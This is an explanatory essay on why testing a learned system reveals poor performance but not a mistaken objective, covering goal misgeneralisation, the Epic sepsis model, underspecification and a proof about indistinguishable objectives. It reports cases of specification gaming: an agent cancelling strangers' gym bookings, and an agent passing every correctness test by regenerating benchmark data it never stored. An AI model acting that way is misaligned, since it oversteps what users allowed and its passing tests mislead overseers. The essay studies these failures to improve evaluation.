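# Why testing a learned system finds poor performance but not a badly chosen objective

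## Two ways a learned system can fail the person who asked for it

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. A developer supplies examples of the right answer, or a way of scoring what the program does, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it matches the examples or scores well. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the developer does this, and who judges whether the results are acceptable. The program can disappoint the principal because it is bad at what the developer asked of it, or because it is good at that but the developer asked for the wrong thing.

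In stories about genies, a wish can disappoint because the genie botches a sensible request or because a foolish wisher gets exactly what he asked for and regrets it. Cassie Kozyrkov, then chief decision engineer at Google Cloud, talked about genies to a business audience at the Unleash conference in London. HR Magazine's *Cassie Kozyrkov* quotes her as saying, "It's never the lamp or the genie that's dangerous; it's an unskilled wisher." She had in mind a careless wisher rather than a wicked one. In the same keynote she advised, "Trust nothing, test everything".

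She argued for testing by comparing it to school. To find out whether a student has learned calculus, a teacher sets exam questions rather than taking the student's word for it or looking inside the student's brain. The blogger ahmadnazir (2020), in *The AI safety mindset*, took notes on another of her talks, where she added that the questions have to be ones the student has not seen before. Kozyrkov (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It When AI Makes Mistakes?*, wrote that the reason for testing is that builders should make each system earn their trust.

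An exam like that will catch an ineffective genie, meaning a system that performs poorly. It is much less clear that it will catch a foolish wisher, meaning a person who chose the wrong objective, because a student can get full marks in calculus when the employer needed bookkeeping. Kozyrkov seems to have treated careful wishing and testing as separate duties. "Wish responsibly" and "Test everything!" are separate rules in ahmadnazir's list of twelve, and in London she also warned her audience to look at who sets and marks the exam. Neither rule settles whether thorough testing can make up for careless wishing.

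Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the user of an imaginary "Outcome Pump" defines a function over possible futures, and the machine resets time until events score well on it. The function gives a huge negative value to any future in which someone presses the user's Emergency Regret Button. The machine then produces a future that scores very well, in which a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button.

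### How a wish becomes a trained system

Kozyrkov described machine learning as "thing labelling with examples rather than instructions". To build a cat detector, for example, people label a set of photographs "cat" or "not cat". The program takes in a photograph and outputs a guess, which depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the guesses are worthless. A formula called the loss measures how far they are from the labels, and the training procedure repeatedly changes the parameters a little to lower the loss. After enough rounds, the guesses mostly match the labels, and with luck they are also right for photographs the program was not trained on.

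For some tasks, nobody can label every correct action, such as a robot's movement at each moment of the day, but a developer may be able to score the overall result. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, count the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as part of what the designer specifies. The designer therefore expresses what they want through several decisions, and can make a mistake in any of them.

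The notation in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) covers both kinds of training. Each setting $\theta$ of the parameters gives a program $f_\theta$, and a scoring function $s(f_\theta, D_{train})$ rates that program on the training data. Training looks for a $\theta$ with a good score. The principal's wishes enter only through $s$ and $D_{train}$, so if neither reflects something the principal cares about, the score does not favour programs that respect it.

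Whether a picture of a tiger should be labelled "cat" depends on what the detector is for, as ahmadnazir noted under Kozyrkov's rule that "the objective is subjective". Someone who wants to keep the detected cats as pets needs the tiger excluded, while a zoologist collecting pictures of the cat family would want it included. The right label can't be determined from the photograph alone, and the same pictures and training procedure will produce either detector, depending on which label the labeller chose.

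The paper *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* makes this a general claim: reference labels, which the field likes to call ground truth, come from arrangements of people and technology and are never neutral measurements. Some tasks do leave less room for argument. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of choosing the tiles in a CAPTCHA test that contain a traffic light, where a precise description is relatively easy to write. (Anyone who has hesitated over a tile showing only the pole will know that somebody had to make a ruling even there.)

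Programmers who write software by hand have to make some of these decisions explicitly. Someone writing rules for recognising a cat would eventually have to decide whether tigers count. In machine learning, the developer writes down little beyond an objective and a dataset, so Kozyrkov, in *Staying Safe in the AI Future*, asked developers to deliberately restore the careful thought that ordinary coding had required.

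### The wanted outcome, the stated objective and the behaviour

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, then at DeepMind, named three specifications that can differ from one another. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind. The design specification is what the designer uses to build the system. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system ends up doing. Shah and colleagues summarise them as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. For a buyer of pets, the wish is a set of pictures of animals that could live in a flat, the blueprint is the labels and the loss, and the behaviour is the set of pictures the detector picks out.

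In plainer words, these are the wanted outcome, the stated objective and the resulting behaviour. The wanted outcome is the hardest to specify. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper on software that AI agents write, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that what people want from a program has no authoritative written form. Once somebody writes it down, it becomes part of the requirements and may be wrong. People can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement, and they discover some wants only when they use the product. In one of the paper's examples, a person doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. So it seems best to define the wanted outcome as whatever the principal would accept on seeing what actually happened, including conditions that nobody thought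 to mention.

A specification error occurs when the stated objective differs from the wanted outcome. A competence failure occurs when the system fails to achieve the stated objective. One kind of failure doesn't fit neatly into either category. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that used the wrong order. Although the reward was still correct, the agent followed the new partner too, steering skilfully round the obstacles while collecting penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

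When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence. Following the wrong bot is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a different goal from the stated one in new situations, even though the training feedback was correct. The stated objective was well chosen here, and since the agent did badly by it, a test with a misleading partner would show the fault.

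The objective given to a system can differ from the one people wanted without doing any harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, uses $G_H(\pi)$ for the expected value of a policy $\pi$ (a complete way of behaving) by the humans' objective, and $G_S(\pi)$ for its expected value by the criterion that the designers gave the system. If $G_S$ is twice $G_H$, both rank all policies alike and nobody is worse off. The criterion is defective if a policy outside $\Pi_H$, the set of policies that the humans would accept, can rank highest under $G_S$. This defect doesn't mean the system will follow such a policy, because it may never find it. The paper therefore advises tracing an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them before blaming the objective.

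### Verification, validation and the validation set

Software engineers have for decades called this the distinction between verification and validation. Verification compares a system with its written specification, and validation compares it with the needs of the people who wanted it. In 1984 Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?", and for verification it is "am I building the product right?" *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) sorts the usual software tests the same way. Acceptance testing, in which users confirm that the system does what they need, is validation, and the lower-level tests of code against specification are verification. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply the same definitions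 to AI in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Even a formal proof, the strongest form of verification, can establish only that a program meets its requirements in every situation that the proof's model of the world admits. It cannot establish that the requirements describe what anyone wanted, as Krentsel and colleagues stress, or that the model resembles the world. Their running example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves each piece of data under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent with the task of speeding one up achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. It did so by exploiting the benchmark's predictable data, which it regenerated on the fly instead of storing. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not written down that a store must store what its clients give it, a requirement few people would think to state.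 They call such a result a false acceptance, meaning that the test passes a system that its principal would reject in use. In this case, both the missing requirement and the predictable benchmark data contributed to the false acceptance.

Machine learning also has a step called validation, and the word can mislead an outsider. Developers divide their labelled data into parts. In the scheme described in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the size of the network, that training does not adjust. A separate team keeps the test set away from the developers, so that a good score on it reflects learning and not memory. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) defines a valid model as one that maintains its performance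 on new, independent data from the population of interest.

Aviation engineers give much the same measurement the opposite name, verification. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), which works from the draft-to-certification process of the standard ED-324, classes checking that a model's error on the test dataset stays within set bounds as verification. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) reports significant inconsistencies in what the literature takes model validation to mean, so neither camp is misusing a settled term. But by Boehm's questions, the aviation engineers have the better word. Suppose the labellers marked every tiger as a cat, and the developer set aside a fifth of the photographs for validation. A detector that calls every tiger a cat will score well on that fifth. The score is useful evidence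 that the detector reproduces the labels on new pictures, but it doesn't show whether the labels suit a buyer of pets.

Held-out data could also test the objective if the buyer went through the detector's picks himself and marked the animals he would take home, whatever the original labels were. The picks would then be compared with the outcome he wanted, which would count as validation in the engineering sense. The usual random split of one labelled dataset doesn't make that comparison. Companies sometimes get closer by trying the system on real users. Most of the practitioners in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) took system validation to mean showing that a project improves the firm's key metrics, typically through A/B tests, which compare users who get the new system with users who do not. These tests at least measure consequences, but the metrics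 are also chosen by someone and may be chosen badly.

### Good and bad objectives, effective and ineffective systems

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, recount a report from August 2026 of an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, meaning that it satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework to get marks.

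The gym-goer asked for what anyone would ask for, so it may seem harsh to call him a foolish wisher. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan observe that a friend sent to fetch coffee will not snatch a cup from a stranger, though nobody told the friend not to. They propose measuring how far an AI system strays from such unspoken assumptions, and in their view a decent genie fills in what the wisher left out. Kozyrkov put the responsibility on the person using the tool. Whoever is to blame, the request as stated omitted a condition that mattered, and a check on whether the agent secured a place would have recorded a success.

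People are most likely to misread a system that is ineffective and also has a bad objective. If an agent tries to cancel a stranger's booking and fails, its user stays on the waiting list. He sees a clumsy agent and may well look for a better one. Of the four cases below, only the one with the cancelled reservations comes from a news report; the others are variations on it.

| | Effective system | Ineffective system |
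|---|---|---|
| Good objective: "Book me a place if one is free, otherwise put me on the waiting list." | The agent finds the class full and joins the waiting list. The user is content. | The agent books the right class on the wrong day. The user sees the mistake and knows whose it is. |
| Bad objective: "Get me into that class." | The agent cancels other people's reservations and books the place. By the letter of the request, it has succeeded. | The agent tries to cancel a reservation and fails. The user blames the agent and repeats the same request to another. |

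## What a held-out test measures and which failures it finds

A held-out test estimates how often a finished system will be wrong on new cases. To test the cat detector, a developer shuffles 50,000 labelled photographs, sets 10,000 aside, and trains the detector on the other 40,000. The developer then freezes the detector's parameters and runs it on the 10,000 photographs set aside. The rule for scoring each output is called the criterion. Here it gives 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The test error is the average of these scores, so 300 mismatches give a test error of 3%.

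Kozyrkov's school exam is attractive because the developer doesn't need to understand how the detector works. But a developer who studies the 300 mistakes, adjusts the detector and runs it on the same photographs again has in effect started training on them, and the second score will probably overstate the detector's accuracy.

### What the average estimates

Let $P$ be the distribution that the labelled photographs come from, and let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss, between 0 and 1, when the detector $f$ sees photograph $x$ with label $y$. The developer wants to know the expected loss,

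$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

which is the average over everything that source could ever supply. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call this the generalisation error and distinguish it from the test error, which covers only the $n$ cases at hand:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. If the $n$ cases are independent draws from $P$, and the developer fixed $f$ before drawing them, then

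$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R_P(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured error of 3% means the true error is between roughly 1.6% and 4.4%, with at least 95% confidence. With only 100 cases, the margin is almost 14 points. Halving any margin takes four times as many cases.

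The margin does not depend on the distribution $P$ or on the detector, which could have ten parameters or ten billion. The conditions are easy to break, however. Ten frames from one video of one cat are not ten independent cases. If the developer tries 1,000 detectors on the same test set and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, which widens the margin to about 2.3 points. If the developer designs each new detector in response to the last one's score, even that calculation no longer applies.

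*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result of such a test as a contract about average performance on future data from $P$. The contract covers only that source of cases and those labels.

### Memorisation, weak learning and leakage

A program could store all 40,000 training photographs with their labels and answer "not cat" to any other picture. Its training error would be zero. If half the test photographs showed cats, its test error would be about 50%, and the gap between the two errors would reveal the memorisation. A program that has learned too little does badly on both sets.

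A poor score is not always obvious, because it depends on what a useless program would have scored. In a hospital where 7 patients in 100 develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a program that always answers "no sepsis" is right 93% of the time. Medical researchers therefore often report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply to it directly, since it compares pairs of patients, so researchers usually estimate the margin by resampling their data.)

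Leakage is harder to catch. It occurs when the program gets information during the test that it would not have, or would get too late, in actual use. D'Amour and colleagues mention a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. A random split leaves the ink in both the training and test data, so the network scores well on both. To expose the leak, testers have to hold out cases as they look when the system would be needed, which here means skin that nobody has marked yet.

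### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis at short intervals so that staff can start treatment early. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's documents reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

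In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They went back through about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's own alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

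Epic's test and the Michigan test differed in how they defined sepsis as well as in their patients. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan group used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Part of the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore comes from the change in definition and can't count as a competence failure.

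A later University of Michigan study, described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), isolates the effect of timing better. The researchers took 77,000 adult patients at one institution and varied only which of the model's predictions they counted. When they counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked sepsis patients above the others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely above chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data encoded the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Earlier prediction is also harder, so this leakage may not explain the whole drop.

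An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the antibiotic prescription "a feature from the future" that would be unavailable in deployment. That seems slightly off, because the model keeps recalculating and can use the prescription once it reaches the record. By then, though, the doctor already knows what the model is meant to predict.

Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a second version that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the locally tuned version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They counted only predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that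 a clinician had recognised sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the old timing problem has mostly gone. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

Two other studies of version 2 show how much an average depends on the definition of sepsis and the unit of evaluation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the same model's scores on 198,494 encounters with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical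 Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) kept one definition and changed the unit of evaluation. Using each patient's highest relevant score gave an AUROC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. Evaluating the predictions hour by hour gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the time windows they chose. They also tested the version without local tuning. Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained model and a different method of marking individual predictions, and got 0.84.

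### When the cases come from somewhere else

Even when nobody disputes the objective, $R_P(f)$ describes performance on the source $P$, and the hospital that buys the system draws its patients from a different distribution $Q$, a difference called distribution shift. Suppose a model errs on 3% of patients like those in the old data, and a tenth of the buyer's patients are of a kind that never appeared there. The model may get all of those right or all of them wrong, so its error at the new hospital could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. Testing another million patients from the old source would measure the 3% more precisely but would not narrow that range.

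Version 2 of the sepsis model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of large referral hospitals, where more patients developed sepsis and often did so later in their stay. Wong and colleagues think sepsis that begins in hospital, in patients with already complicated conditions, is harder to predict than sepsis that patients have when they arrive at the emergency department. They recommend that each health system validate the model on its own patients. Zhang and colleagues write that test data in general usually do not fully represent future data. This is one reason they also want online testing, in which developers keep checking the system after it enters service.

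### Equal scores, different systems

Suppose that in a collection of photographs every cat is on a sofa and every sofa has a cat on it. Let $a$ be 1 if the picture shows a cat's outline and $b$ be 1 if it shows a sofa. For any weight $w$, the detector

$$f_w = w\,a+(1-w)\,b$$

gives the same output on every picture in the collection, because $a=b$ throughout. A held-out test that draws on this collection cannot tell the detector that recognises cats ($w=1$) from the detector that recognises furniture ($w=0$). One picture of an empty sofa would do it.

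D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many programs with about equally good held-out scores. They retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters, among other things. The held-out scores stayed about the same. But in every application they examined, the retrained copies behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness.

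The disagreement between copies makes this a separate problem. If the only trouble were that the training data misrepresented the world (as with the surgical ink), copies from the same procedure ought to fail in the same way. Here the available data don't determine which program training produces, so an arbitrary setting does. A program with the desired behaviour may already be among the high scorers, so requiring that behaviour need not lower held-out performance, and the results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

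Their stress tests take several forms. One breaks the ordinary score down by group, so that an average over all patients doesn't hide a bad result for some of them. Another changes the whole test set in a known way, for example by adding noise to the images or collecting them with a different instrument. A third compares matched pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

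Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing, a relative of this last method, for programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance. In *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note that machine learning researchers tend to use "testing" to mean estimating accuracy, while software testers use it to mean a broader evaluation of how the system behaves. Underspecification is a good reason to do the broader evaluation.

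### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation raises the same difficulty for systems that act. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not played. The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A computer generates the levels, so new ones are always available for testing.

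In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind, then tested them with the coin at random accessible points. The agents generally ignored the coin. They avoided enemies and obstacles as competently as before and ran to the right-hand end. During training, going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agents would have scored very well on any number of new levels with the coin in its usual place.

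Langosco and colleagues propose a definition that separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. They compare $p_{agt}(\tau)$, the probability of that sequence if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, with $p_{dev}(\tau)$, its probability if it came from a mechanism with no particular goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward in the new setting is low but, on average, $p_{agt}(\tau)>p_{dev}(\tau)$. They calculated these quantities only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they argued from the agent's behaviour, and ran further experiments that favoured "move right" over the rival explanation "move to the wall". Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise its failure is one of capability.

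Such an agent's test score can make it look partly successful, because even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper considers it plausible that the 3.63-point difference came only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

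In CoinRun, agents became much better at going after the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. Agents needed more variety in a maze game where they had to find a piece of cheese. Those trained with the cheese anywhere within a small region of the top right corner still headed for the corner, and the region had to become quite large before that stopped.

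An agent in an unfamiliar situation may show no sign of uncertainty until it has already gone wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help and compared several rules for when they should ask. Help consistently improved performance, but the rules based on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. An agent like that can't detect that the coin has moved, so someone else has to think of testing it with the coin in a different place.

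The same thing happens with language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of asking the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?"

### New cases, same objective

A developer can find the faults in the sepsis model at a new hospital, the cat detector that recognises sofas and the agent that runs past the coin by changing only the test cases, without reconsidering the objective. The new hospital's patients have diagnoses, the empty sofa is labelled "not cat", and an agent that misses the coin earns no reward, so each system scores poorly under the existing labels or reward. The hard part is thinking of the right cases, and sometimes paying for them.

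This works only where the stated objective specifies a definite and correct answer for the new case. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, which training had never required anyone to decide. Once the designer decides on lines, they can count choosing the gem as a failure in a further test.

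In the sepsis case, no number of extra patients labeled by billing codes and the time of the doctor's order would have led anyone to the definition the Michigan group preferred. The group had to bring it from outside the data.

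## Why a test built from the objective cannot see an error in it

The need for a definition from outside the data is not peculiar to sepsis. A short argument suggests that no amount of testing will reveal an error in an objective if the tester takes the standard of correctness from the objective itself:

1. A test compares what a system does with a criterion.
2. The tester takes the criterion from the stated objective.
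3. So the verdict depends on the system's behaviour and the stated objective, and not on the wanted outcome.

Zhang and colleagues define testing as any activity that aims to detect differences between existing and required behaviour, so someone has to specify the required behaviour. William Howden wrote in 1981, in a passage reproduced by DevelopSense, that testing needs an external mechanism for checking the output, which he called the test oracle. It could be a table, a hand calculation or an informal description of the design. The oracle has to be external to the program, but it can come from the same document or dataset that the programmers used.

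The second step describes a common practice. In machine learning, the data serve as the oracle (Seca, 2021, *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*), and they do not always represent the problem correctly. When a developer splits one set of labelled photographs into training and test sets, the test labels follow the same rules as the training labels. The argument fails when developers instead test against a criterion that reflects what the principal wants.

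The conclusion is only that the verdict is a function $T(f,S)$ of the system $f$ and the stated objective $S$, and that the wanted outcome is not one of its inputs. The wanted outcome normally influences $S$, since whoever wrote $S$ was trying to express it. For example, a person who wants pet cats will label dogs "not cat" without being told to. But any part of the wanted outcome they leave out of $S$ can't affect the verdict.

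### A proof for the simple case

No statistician, however good, can find traces of the error in the test data if a simple condition holds.

Let $D$ be everything the tester records, including inputs, labels or rewards, outputs and scores. Suppose the principal wants either $W_0$, which the stated objective matches, or $W_1$, which it does not. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the probability distributions of $D$ in the two cases. An alarm is any rule that takes $D$ and either sounds, to signal a bad objective, or stays silent. If $R$ is the set of datasets for which it sounds, then it sounds with probability $P_0(R)$ when the objective is good and $P_1(R)$ when the objective is bad. If $P_0=P_1$, then

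$$P_0(R)=P_1(R)\quad\text{for every } R.$$

A test that flags 5% of good objectives therefore flags exactly 5% of bad ones, and it can catch every bad objective only by flagging every objective. A larger dataset or a cleverer rule doesn't help, because the proof holds for $D$ of any size and for any set $R$. Someone who thought the objective had a one-in-five chance of being wrong before the test should still think so afterwards, whatever the result.

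Suppose the pet buyer and the zoologist from the first section each order a cat detector, and the developer uses the same photographs for both, with tigers labelled as cats. The training procedure doesn't take the customer's plans as an input, so both customers get the same detector with the same 3% test error, although the labels suit only the zoologist. Even a tester who inspected every parameter couldn't tell which customer had ordered it.

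Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to how a language model would behave outside its tests. Two hypotheses about the model are behaviourally equivalent if they give identical distributions over the data an evaluation can produce, in which case no decision rule based on those data can separate them. In the case of the two customers, a tester could know the detector's behaviour completely and still not know what the customer wanted.

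Exact equality is a strong condition, and in practice people's wants often leave some mark on the data. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) covers the general case with the Neyman–Pearson lemma and the total variation distance,

$$TV(P_0,P_1)=\sup_R\,|P_0(R)-P_1(R)|,$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An alarm's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05, an alarm that sounds for 5% of good objectives catches at most 10% of bad ones. More data can help here. If the cases are independent and their distributions differ at all, the distance for the whole dataset approaches 1 as cases accumulate. If the distributions are identical, it stays at zero.

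The result depends on whether the data would have looked different if the principal had wanted something else, or if the objective had been sound. Some bad objectives can be detected. Seca describes how Liem and Panichella trained models with different learning algorithms and looked for pictures on which the predictions disagreed. This helped them find ambiguous labels, such as when a picture shows a bucket of oranges and the labeller has to choose one word. But if a labeller consistently labels tigers as cats, all the models learn the same mistake, so it produces no disagreement.

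### Six patients and three places

A bad objective can also make the worse of two systems do better on the test. Suppose a hospital has three places on a programme of extra care and wants to give them to the patients with the greatest need. It has no record of need, but it does have its bills, so the developer trains a system to predict each patient's yearly cost. The three patients with the highest predictions get the places. A real American health-care algorithm used cost to choose patients in a similar way, but the figures below are invented.

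| Patient | Need | Yearly cost | Perfect cost predictor | Weaker cost predictor | Choice by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | | | place |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | place | place | place |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | | place | place |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | place | place | |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | place | | |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | | | |
| **Cost captured** | | | 31 | 28 | 23 |
| **Need captured** | | | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The test scores each program by how much of the attainable cost the three patients it picks account for. The perfect predictor scores 31 out of 31 and the weaker one scores 28, so the developer keeps the perfect predictor. But it captures only 10 of the 16 attainable units of need, while the weaker one captures 13. Choosing patients by need would score lowest on the test, at 23 out of 31. Drawing lots would capture 11.5 units of need on average, more than the perfect predictor does.

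The trouble comes mostly from patient 1, who has the greatest need but low bills, perhaps because he seldom gets to see a doctor, and from patient 5, who has high bills but little need. The weaker predictor gives patient 5's place to patient 3, so it captures less cost but more need. However, a low score on cost doesn't by itself show that a program meets more need. If a program gave patient 2's place to patient 6, it would capture less of both, with 22 units of cost and only 7 of need.

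Need and cost are almost unrelated in these six patients, with a correlation of about 0.05. In a population where the two rise and fall together, a better cost predictor would usually also make better choices. The test can't show which kind of population the hospital has. If each patient's need were equal to his cost, the perfect predictor would be what the hospital wanted, and it would still score 31 out of 31.

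*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses $Y^*$ for the outcome that interests experts and policymakers, and $Y$ for its proxy. A systematic difference between the two is called outcome measurement error. The hospital's test measures how well the program predicts cost ($Y$), but the hospital cares about need ($Y^*$). Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that such a mismatch leads people to overestimate a program's accuracy, and that it persists regardless of any limitations in the data. For the hospital, this means that adding bills from another six million patients, even without clerical errors, would not make cost a better measure of need.

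Replacing cost with a need score would give the hospital a better objective, but need may not be the right target either. Tal points out that decision makers typically want to predict what would happen in a situation that has not occurred. The hospital might want to know how much better each patient would do with a place in the programme than without one, and the programme may not be able to help some patients with great need. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites a paper by Coston and colleagues on why risk under past decisions can differ from risk under a specified alternative.

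### Three gaps, and what a proof can close

In the hospital example, the data are accurate and the program predicts perfectly, so the only fault is in the objective. Real failures usually combine several faults. Krentsel and colleagues offer a way to separate the faults in software that AI agents write, and it also works for learned systems.

They write $I$ for intent, which is what the stakeholders want the program to do once it is in use. The requirements $R$ are the written approximation of that intent. The environment model $M$ contains the assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run, such as the machines, the workload and the possible failures. The evaluator $E$ is the acceptance procedure, which may be a code review, a test suite or a formal proof. An agent keeps revising a program $P$ until

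$$E(P,R,M)=\text{pass},$$

and the program then goes to work in the real world $W$ (here standing for the world, not for what someone wants). Neither $I$ nor $W$ appears in the formula.

The requirement gap is the difference between $R$ and $I$. It can come from an omission, as when "put and get values" leaves out that a value must survive a crash, or from an ambiguity, as when the networking and billing teams understand "prioritise VIP traffic" differently. It can also arise when two requirements conflict or stakeholders change their minds. In one of the paper's cases, an optimiser had to balance the load among the "experts" of a language model, which are sub-networks that share the work. The optimiser improved its score by sending no traffic to some of them. The objective did not require every expert to receive some work, and Krentsel and colleagues think the requirement gap is enough to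 explain the result.

The model gap is the difference between $M$ and $W$. For example, a proof that a database survives crashes may assume that the storage device saves data permanently on command, but the actual device may not.

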